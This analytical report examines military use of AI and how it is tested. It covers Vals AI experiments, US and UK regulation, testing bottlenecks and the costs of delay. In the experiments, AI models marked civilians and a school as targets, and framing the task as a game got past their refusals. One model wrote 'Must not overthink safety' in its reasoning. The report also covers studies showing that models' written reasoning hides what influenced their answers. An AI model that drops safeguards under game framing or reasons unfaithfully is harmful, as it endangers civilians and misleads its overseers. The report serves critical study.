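In the first experiment, models marked targets in drone pictures, most of them artificial, of an invented battlefield in eastern Ukraine. The battlefield had soldiers and armoured vehicles as well as civilians, medics and press. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro marked at least one target in 79 per cent of trials and Claude Opus 5.5 in 71 per cent, according to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*. GPT-6 Astra did so in 6 per cent of trials, but in 92 per cent after the researchers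 told it that the scene was a game.

IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* notes that those percentages count any selection, right or wrong, so they are not error rates. A model that marked only tanks would score as badly as one that marked only ambulances. Vals AI reports that models often picked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers, but it did not set out to measure targeting accuracy.

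In the second setting, a model reported whether people were visible in pictures from an observer drone. After each positive report, it received a picture of the same spot after a strike, showing craters and bodies. Albeu reports that GPT-6 Astra stopped cooperating in the seventh round and Claude Opus 5.5 in the eighteenth, while five models continued to the end. In another run, illustrated by Vals AI, Astra went through all 30 locations and received a picture of the aftermath after 20 of its reports. Editing the pictures to look like a video game cut Opus 5.5's refusal rate from about 90 per cent to about 20 per cent.

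The third setting comes closest to measuring an error rate because the right answer was known. Vals AI showed each model real satellite images of Minab taken before the February strike and asked it 32 times to mark military targets. The table gives the share of trials in which each model marked the school.

| Model | Ordinary request | Described as a game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 72% |
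| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 44% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 34% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 31% | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 34% |

Calling the task a game made a clear difference only to the OpenAI models. It changed one trial for each of the two Claude models, which could be chance. Zero errors in 32 trials is still compatible with an error rate of about 9 per cent, and all the trials concern one school. The zero-error results also may not show that OpenAI's models recognised the building, because if they had, calling the task a game should not have led them to treat it as a target.

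### How far the test applies to a real targeting system

The test leaves out most of what surrounds a model in military use. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a Bloomberg report, notes that the researchers did not include human oversight, legal checks or American doctrine, and had no access to the versions that companies adapt for government. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* adds that these models are unlikely to steer drones in real time, because they respond slowly and drones have little onboard computing power. Vals AI is more worried that someone will use the models to label large amounts of combat video, then train a small recognition model for drones on those labels, including the incorrect ones.

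Anthropic replied that the examples clearly break its rules and that the test measures Claude's image recognition, not its competence in real operations. Both points are fair, but real operations also involve image recognition. A human reviewer might have rejected the school as a target, but the strike on Minab shows that people can also approve such a target.

Vals AI's test also mixes a model's tendency to refuse with its ability to distinguish a school from a barracks, and an army would want to measure these separately. Refusal is a safeguard when a militia asks for targets but a fault when an authorised analyst does, since the analyst needs an accurate answer. Training a model to refuse more often would improve its results in this test without making it better at identifying targets.

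Results can also change quickly between versions. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked a target in only 6 per cent of the satellite trials, against 92 per cent for Opus 5.5, according to Albeu. Vals AI attributes the rise to Anthropic's January 2026 revision of the document that sets out how Claude should behave. This explanation is plausible, but the newer model differs in many other ways. Whatever the cause, an army that had tested the older model would have learned very little about the newer one.

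### Can a model explain its own answer?

A language model can write reasons for its advice, but it generates them in the same way as the advice itself, and they may not accurately describe how it reached that advice. Even so, these written reasons make it look far more explainable than an image recogniser with a heat map.

Lamparth and colleagues varied the length of the simulated discussion as a small check of whether it affects the model's decision. Longer discussions led to more actions and fewer passive ones, whereas length should have made no difference if the model had decided first and written the discussion to fit. So the written text does affect the decision, but it may leave out other things that also affected it.

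Planted clues provide better evidence, as with the watermarks on photographs of cats and dogs. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic inserted hints into test questions and picked out the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of those cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. Later that year, METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, found that written reasoning was much more informative when the hint was too complicated to use without working through it in writing. Both studies tested models that are now more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test on military tasks.

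The rewording experiment by Shrivastava and colleagues suggests that any staff could check a model's recommendation by replacing a word in the prompt with a synonym. If the recommendation changes, strategic reasons alone don't fully explain either version.

Written reasoning is still worth checking for signs of trouble. In the drone survey, Kimi wrote in its reasoning that people were lying on the ground, then wrote "Must not overthink safety" before reporting them. (NDTV describes that phrase as an instruction from the researchers, but Vals AI prints it as the model's own reasoning.) A monitor that searched for such sentences could have stopped the run. Reassuring text deserves less weight. When Claude Opus 5.5 stopped, it wrote "I'm troubled that I didn't stop sooner", which does not explain why it had continued or make it likely to stop earlier next time.

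A draft defence bill that a US Senate committee approved in June 2026 would require autonomous weapons to keep records of "target selection data and logic" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). If a language model's recorded "logic" is only its own written explanation, investigators will not be able to rerun the case. To do that, they need the exact question, the temperature and the model's version, so armies should record these.

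### The case against general-purpose models

Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in 2024 that armed forces may need to keep commercial general-purpose models out of military systems altogether. Developers train these models on text from the open internet, where an enemy can plant misleading material. The training data also contain personal information that others can extract and use to find people. An enemy can also study the models' weaknesses, because the same or closely related models are sold to the public. Khlaaf and West added in 2025 that AI companies were replacing established safety engineering, in which a tolerable failure rate is set beforehand, with looser tests of their own.

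The difficulty of writing an assurance case for a chatbot strongly supports their argument. The first stage requires a statement of what the system is for, but a general-purpose model has no specific purpose. The third requires a description of the training data, which the developer usually keeps secret. The evidence from the fifth stage no longer applies once the company releases a new version.

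The problem with using language models for most military questions is that nobody knows how often they are wrong. Some critics, including Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), make the simpler objection that the models are probabilistic, but that alone is not decisive. Radar is also probabilistic, and armies use it because engineers have measured its error rate.

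### Can narrow use, testing and review suffice?

Defenders can answer that nobody has to certify the whole model, because an army can approve it for one task, test it on that task, and have a person check the output before anyone acts on it. Opinio Juris similarly calls for testing whether a system that assists people is fit for its purpose under real conditions of use, but warns that armies are adopting language models much faster than anyone can test them.

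Testing works when a task has a known answer. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), models estimated where 6,000 photographs were taken. The best model had a median error of 37 kilometres, compared with 151 for top players of an online geography game, though the players worked with different photographs. It placed 23.7 per cent of the photographs within a kilometre of the correct location. An analyst can tell from these figures that the model is accurate enough to narrow a search but not to aim a missile. Testers cannot produce similar figures for a task such as recommending a response to China, which has no known answer.

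Human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because careful review takes up much of the time the model saves. In another of Anthropic's tests, a model took about 11 minutes to link social media accounts across some 37,000 words of invented posts, which a person would need about two and a half hours just to read. A reviewer who reads everything saves no time, while one who reads only the model's conclusions cannot see what it missed and is exposed to automation bias. According to NDTV, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine tells the military to avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", but this does not give reviewers more time to check that output.

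The defenders' reply is most convincing where a model adds a check instead of replacing one. NDTV reports that several targeting experts hope software will compare target lists with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. A false alarm would take a few minutes to check, and if the software missed a school, the army would be no worse off than before, provided staff kept up their other checks. Using a model to rank a thousand targets a day is riskier because a wrong entry near the top could lead directly to a strike.

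### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed limits on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Only the objection to weapons was about reliability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence and offered to help with research, but said today's models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them, as quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*.

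Transformer compares this with driverless taxis. Waymo put its taxis on the road only after collecting millions of miles of driving data and testing them rigorously with human oversight, and they still work only in carefully mapped places. Nobody has done the equivalent for autonomous weapons, which would have to work in places that haven't been mapped this way. The Vals AI results from November support Amodei's view, and his own company's models marked the school most often.

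The Pentagon responded publicly by insisting on "any lawful use" of the models it buys, and it says that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. It did not argue that the models are reliable enough. If a human stays in the loop, the two sides disagree more about who sets the limits than about how well the models work. But the revised doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Without a person to catch errors, the Pentagon would need to know the models' failure rates, which nobody has yet measured.

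## Which research has reached fielded systems, and what holds back the rest?

Of the methods developed to make military AI explainable, robust or fail-safe, only runtime assurance has a public record of saving lives in service. A few others have flown on test aircraft or become test software, but most have only been published in journals. DARPA has given the Pentagon software that could help measure how often some models fail, but getting people to use such software is harder than delivering it.

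### How far the methods have got

| Stage reached | Methods | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Used in operations | Runtime assurance for human pilots | Auto GCAS, on F-16s since 2014 |
| Flown or tested | Runtime assurance for neural networks, control barrier functions | X-62A flights from 2022 to 2024 |
| Handed over as a tool | Libraries of attacks, tests with degraded images, saliency software | HEART, Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit, the toolkit from DARPA's explainable AI programme |
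| Published only | Certified defences, conformal prediction, proofs about collision-avoidance networks | Papers and laboratory experiments |

Secret programmes may have gone further, and a contractor can use a published method without telling anyone. Auto GCAS ranks high partly because research on it began early, in the 1980s. It also had an obvious customer, because the Air Force could count the pilots the service was losing in crashes, while nobody keeps a comparable count of misidentified vehicles.

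### From GARD to HEART

The best-documented handover of a tool began with GARD, DARPA's programme on deceiving image recognition. In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said the agency had given some of the programme's tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon had set up in 2022 to spread AI through the department. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports Turek's explanation that DARPA works very early in research and so needs a partner that can pass results on to everyone else. DARPA also released the tools as open-source software for civilian use.

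One of those tools was the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the library of attacks and defences that GARD had extended. CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) programme pays for shared test software. With JATIC, IBM turned its library into the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART). According to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, a page for a workshop of defence testers, the changes focus the library on military uses such as drones and surveillance, and make it follow open-source standards so that it works alongside other test software.

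A tester examining the drone's recogniser would load the network and a set of labelled pictures, choose an attack such as a printed patch, and let the software design the patch against that network. The software then compares the recogniser's scores on clean and altered pictures. JATIC's tools share a common format for models and data, so the tester can also test the same network with Kitware's toolkit, which simulates haze or a different camera, without rewriting everything.

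Both sources show that the tools were delivered. Turek said they "can be customized" for military needs, and the workshop page describes HEART's purpose. Neither source names a weapon that testers have examined with HEART, a fault they found or a purchase that changed as a result. Such details would be evidence of use, but an office that tests secret weapons has good reasons not to publish them.

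GARD set out to find defences, but HEART comes from a testing programme, where it is mainly useful for attacking models before an enemy does. GARD's work on attacks is probably more dependable than its work on defences, because a successful attack proves that a weakness exists. Turek called GARD's defences state of the art, but most published defences have failed once attackers adapted to them.

A library of attacks also goes out of date as researchers invent new ones. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending as planned. Maintaining the library now depends largely on CDAO, which the Pentagon moved under its research and engineering office in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that the move will add bureaucracy and suggests AI is not ready for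 use, while officials promised no extra layers of review. The move might even help test software by bringing CDAO closer to researchers.

Losing staff is a more serious problem. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that CDAO's Responsible AI Office began to build clearer testing processes in spring 2026, then lost people to a buyout scheme and an order to return to the office.

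### Eight bottlenecks and a drone nobody wanted

Many obstacles to safety research also slow military AI in general. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Steckler (2026) sorts them into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and human oversight. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, uses autonomous drones as his main example.

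Steckler's best example is his own squadron. For about a decade the Army tried to pair Apache helicopters with the Shadow, an ageing drone that took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that Apaches could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. Yet the Army named his squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. It was still publishing favourable papers about the pairing in 2024, after it had announced the end of the programme. Steckler blames a culture that promotes people who report success and gives junior leaders no way to report problems.

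Safety research would suffer more than most research from that culture, because a better recogniser gives a programme manager a better drone, while a tougher test may only give a reason to delay. Unless somebody above the manager wants to hear about failures, the manager gains nothing by paying for the test.

### Data and models that testers cannot reach

Secrecy keeps most military data away from universities, which is one reason radar researchers still use images from the 1990s. Secrecy also makes it hard to check whether a system has improved. The latest public accuracy figures for Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, come from a 2024 evaluation by the 18th Airborne Corps. Kane and Chaudhry point out that nobody outside the programme can say whether the software has since caught up with human analysts.

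Much of the data is unusable or missing, so declassifying everything would not solve the problem. In 2024 the manager of Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to supply its programmes with trusted AI, said that the service's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. A Navy technology chief told reporters the service was capturing only a tiny share of the data its warships produce. Steckler contrasts this with Waymo, which has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate. The Pentagon also sometimes pays for a system without buying the right to use the data that system generates, so it cannot use that data to train or test another model.

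Contractors' control of models is another obstacle, because gradient maps, sparse autoencoders and formal proofs all require access to a network's weights. A customer who can only query a model on a company's server can measure its answers but cannot use those methods. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon relies on benchmarks that vendors supply, an arrangement they call "rent-a-bench".

The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute over limits on the use of models. On 1 May 2026 the department increased the number of companies with frontier models on its most secret networks from one to eight. This makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one supplier, but testers now have eight companies' models to examine. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department did not add evaluation staff or equipment to match.

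### Money between the prototype and the purchase

Defence officials call the gap between research and purchasing budgets the "valley of death". It can leave even a successful DARPA prototype without a buyer.

The Replicator initiative was meant to cross this gap quickly. In 2023 the Pentagon promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but it took the money from the services instead of giving Replicator its own budget. The services then insisted on using their existing contracts, and a committee of officers chose the aircraft. By the deadline in August 2025, the initiative had delivered only hundreds of drones. Most were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

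Money set aside for the gap between research and fielding can work. In summer 2025, SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract from a Pentagon fund created for this purpose. Its LUCAS attack drone was flying in combat less than a year later. But operators can see what a drone does and ask for more. They are much less likely to ask for a patch detector or a better measure of uncertainty, so those methods need a buyer at headquarters or a rule that makes every supplier include them.

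### Fewer testers

American law requires field tests of major weapons under realistic combat conditions, with typical users operating them. Testing is expensive, accounting for 21 per cent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 per cent for guided weapons, according to a RAND estimate cited by Steckler.

The services' own agencies carry out most of these tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office Congress created in 1983, approves the test plans for major programmes and reports the results independently. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to that office. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

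Accounts of the size of the cuts differ. Steckler reports that they removed nearly 74 per cent of the staff and 80 per cent of the budget. Kane and Chaudhry say that Hegseth cut the staff roughly in half and allowed seven days to do it. The larger staff figure may include contractors as well as government employees, which would explain the difference.

Since then the office has dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The cuts removed an independent check on the services' tests, not the tests themselves. Two former directors of the office warned that the military might get "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". The office has also not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months, according to Kane and Chaudhry. They do not name a weapon that reached troops with a fault the larger office would have caught, though such a case would be hard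 to prove.

Congress authorised three possible remedies in the defence act for fiscal year 2026: a protected computing environment for testing AI, a joint evaluation team and a committee to decide who is accountable for AI oversight. By August 2026 the deadlines for all three had passed and the Pentagon had established none of them. The same act directed the Pentagon to create a university institute for defence AI. The institute would do training and basic research, so it would not test weapons before they enter service.

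### Updates that outrun their approvals

The Pentagon has to certify that software is secure before connecting it to a military network, which can take 12 to 18 months. Companies release new frontier models every few months, so a company may have already replaced a model by the time the Pentagon approves it. Congress has told the services to accept each other's certifications, but in a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers, nobody reported a process that took less than six months.

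Kane and Chaudhry propose faster provisional security approvals, together with a separate test of whether the model performs its task. The separate test is sensible because a secure chatbot can still output made-up coordinates for a target. Security staff can monitor a network continuously for intrusions, but a wrong coordinate may go unnoticed until after a strike.

Updates can also break equipment that worked before. THAAD, an American missile defence system, failed tests after software upgrades as recently as 2020. Operators know this happens. A defence official told Steckler that the captain of a US warship postponed installing an AI-based update during fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024 because he was unsure about using it in combat. He might have installed it if he had seen convincing test results for the new version, so better testing could have sped up adoption in that case.

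### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules on autonomous weapons contain several of the demands that researchers would make. The 2023 version of the U.S. Department of Defense directive sets these requirements:

| Subject | Requirement | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Realistic tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works against an enemy who adapts | The number of trials and the acceptable failure rate |
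| Human judgement | Designs must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | What is appropriate, and whether a person approves each attack |
| Termination | A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the intended time, area and other limits must stop or ask its operator | How the weapon detects that it has exceeded a limit it cannot measure |
| Controls | Trained operators must be able to see the system's status and switch functions on and off | How much time they need to react |
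| Changes | A substantially different algorithm, target set or environment requires a new senior review | How large a change is substantial |

A runtime monitor can enforce the termination rule, but the rule gives little protection against mistaken identity. It would not stop a drone from attacking a tractor it had mistaken for a target, as long as the attack took place inside the permitted area and before the deadline. The testing requirement has to cover that error, but it contains no numbers. The directive instead makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

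Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against fast attacks if an operator supervises them and the targets are objects rather than people. In urgent cases the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review.

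Breaking Defense (2023) concluded that the new version turned a vague process into a usable one without adding major limits. It is hard to tell how much the process restrains anyone. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a 2019 congressional research report that reported no known case of a weapon going through the senior review, and a Pentagon official who declined in 2023 to discuss individual systems. Perhaps no programme had yet needed the review, or the reviews were secret.

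The directive also depends on DOT&E, the office whose staff Hegseth cut. With fewer people, the office must still oversee standards for testing autonomous weapons after they are modified, set rules for collecting data once they are in service, and judge whether major programmes have tested realistically.

### Strategy and doctrine in 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon published a strategy to make itself an "AI-first" force. The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements on testing, contracts and hiring. The board cannot waive the law on operational tests, but it can waive much of the guidance on testing AI. The strategy also requires the department to field frontier models within 30 days of their release. The department set a July deadline for the first demonstrations from its priority projects. It missed that deadline, according to Kane and Chaudhry,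 and had made no statement on the projects' status by August.

The Joint Staff approved new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. NDTV reports that the document is unclassified but not public. It anticipates AI that acts under human monitoring. It also warns that reliance on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not provide them. An appendix cautions that automation does not replace human thinking. A Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the changes to several years of exercises and war games, so the war with Iran may have had little influence on them.

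How closely people can monitor these systems in practice will depend on the pace of work. Kane and Chaudhry report that intelligence officials want to use Maven to make 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour. If 50 people shared that work equally, each would have three minutes per decision.

### The presidential order and the missing rewrite

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The assurance pillar requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those outside a system's intended operating conditions. If this definition is taken literally, no vehicle recogniser has met it in testing.

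The order would help researchers by requiring standard test methods within 120 days, making research into reliability and control a high priority, and calling for an AI test range. However, the research and the range both depend on money from Congress. The White House and the National Cyber Director review the test methods first, and the agencies may classify them.

Kane and Chaudhry are slightly too harsh when they object that the order names no office to carry out assurance and provides no money for it. The order does tell the defence secretary and the intelligence chief to write the test methods and a risk management strategy, though it leaves open who will run the tests. The 30-day deployment deadline that they attribute to the order is not in the published text. It comes from the January strategy.

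Another clause prohibits companies from having the ability to disable a military AI system, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the order's policies, but can grant waivers of up to a year. The ban on secret changes should help testers by making it more likely that troops use the version that passed. The published text does not require companies to give testers a model's weights or training data.

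The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the order makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI. Commanders can act on that responsibility, but they can answer for a system's error rate only if somebody has measured it.

The order gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. Public sources show no new version as of 2 December, so the 2023 directive remains the only public text, even though the January strategy and the April doctrine already assume faster and more autonomous operations. Tan favours updating the directive's definitions over replacing them. It would be a larger improvement to state the acceptable failure rate for each kind of weapon and the number of trials needed to demonstrate it.

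### A command for autonomous weapons

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to build up drones and robots across all the services. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that calls for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The leaders of Project Agincourt, the effort to create the command, are to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of December and propose a commander by 7 January. Under the memo, if Congress does not pass the necessary law, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The milestones Vincent lists cover careers, powers and the commander, but not test standards.

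MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter of 19 October in which the project's leaders promise that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale". Combat has an advantage over a test range because the conditions are those of the war, but it is a poor way to measure mistaken identity. Crews count the vehicles they destroy but often never learn whether one of them was a tractor, so a drone that attacks too readily could appear to perform best.

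The Senate's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would create a similar command by law. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that section 917 would give it a budget, career fields and operational test authority, and that the House had no matching provision. A command that buys drones, tests them and uses them in war could correct faults very quickly, but it would also judge its own purchases, which makes the weakening of DOT&E more serious.

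### British rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence set out its rules for AI in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. Britain has no exact counterpart to Directive 3000.09, and JSP 936 applies to AI throughout the ministry, including unarmed systems and decision support, which the American directive leaves out. Each part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for its AI, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level.

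A 2022 British policy paper requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in systems that identify, select and attack targets. That phrase is as open to interpretation as the American one. Britain goes further in stating that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. In 2023 a House of Lords committee pointed out that such statements were weak because the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon.

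The two countries also differ in who can stop a project. After the Nimrod disaster, Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority, whose regulators are independent of the teams that buy or fly the aircraft. They protect crews and people on the ground from unsafe flying, so they would examine a drone's geofence more closely than its choice of targets. Lawyers review the weapon separately. In both countries, the published rules describe what officials must do, but not how many projects those officials have stopped.

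Britain is trying to close the funding gap too. In its 2025 defence review, the government committed to spending at least 10 per cent of the equipment budget on new technologies each year. Projects to build test tools and safety monitors will compete with drone projects for that money.

### What delay costs and what haste costs

When Hegseth announced the new command, he said, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). His case is serious, because a soldier waiting for a counter-drone gun can die while officials review it. The Navy ordered the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012 and flew it a year later, but did not clear it for operations until 2019. In 2024, the Navy decided to retire the aircraft.

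Before the full-scale invasion, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system. It can now do so in as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that faulty equipment did not worry him because "if something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

In his counter-drone memo of 28 September 2026, Hegseth applies the same thinking to a purely defensive task. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. If one service has tested a system, the others must use those results and may not repeat a safety review for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials can also give interim approval when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*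 (2026) reports that Hegseth later issued a corrected version.

Reusing test results makes sense for a radio jammer because it works in much the same way in Poland and Arizona. But a new landscape can affect a learned recogniser's performance as much as a new part can, so reviewers would have to treat a move from desert to forest as a material change, even if the equipment is unchanged.

Rushing weapons into service can also make them fail. The US military rushed the M-16 rifle to Vietnam, where it jammed so often that marines could not rely on it. The Pentagon chose the Switchblade drone for its Replicator programme quickly by its own standards, but limited early testing had left the drone unprepared for electronic jamming in Ukraine. Lockheed blamed rushed development and poor quality control for years of failed THAAD tests. The early rush slowed the programme overall, and the first system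 did not enter service until 2008, sixteen years after the contract.

A simple comparison shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a new system would save B lives a month and a test would take t months. Let q be the chance that the system has a serious fault, c the chance that the test finds it, and H the number of lives the fault would cost before anyone noticed and withdrew the system. Testing first saves lives on balance if

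q × c × H > B × t

In an invented example, each month of delay loses two lives, the test takes three months, the chance of a fault is 20 per cent, and the test has a 50 per cent chance of finding it. The test is then worth the wait only if H, the number of people the fault would kill, is more than 60. The formula counts every life equally, which neither the law nor most commanders would do, but it shows why H matters so much.

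H is small when failures are obvious. A drone that cannot resist jamming crashes on its first day, and the crew switches to another model. But if software mistakes buses for army trucks and nobody inspects the wrecks, the failures stay hidden and H can be large. The Ukrainian soldier's remark therefore applies much better to a cheap drone with a human pilot than to a weapon that chooses its own targets. Steckler makes a similar distinction, accepting quick field trials for cheap drones and years of evaluation for advanced aircraft. Price is only a rough guide, though, because a $300 guidance module can also pick the wrong target.

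Interim approval can give soldiers some of a system's benefits before full approval, and give testers data from wartime use. For example, an army could use a recogniser straight away to suggest where a drone should look, and record how often people reject its suggestions. It would let the recogniser choose targets only after those records and separate trials supported a stated error rate. This requires people to label the results, an office with the power to refuse the next step, and contracts that let the government keep the data.
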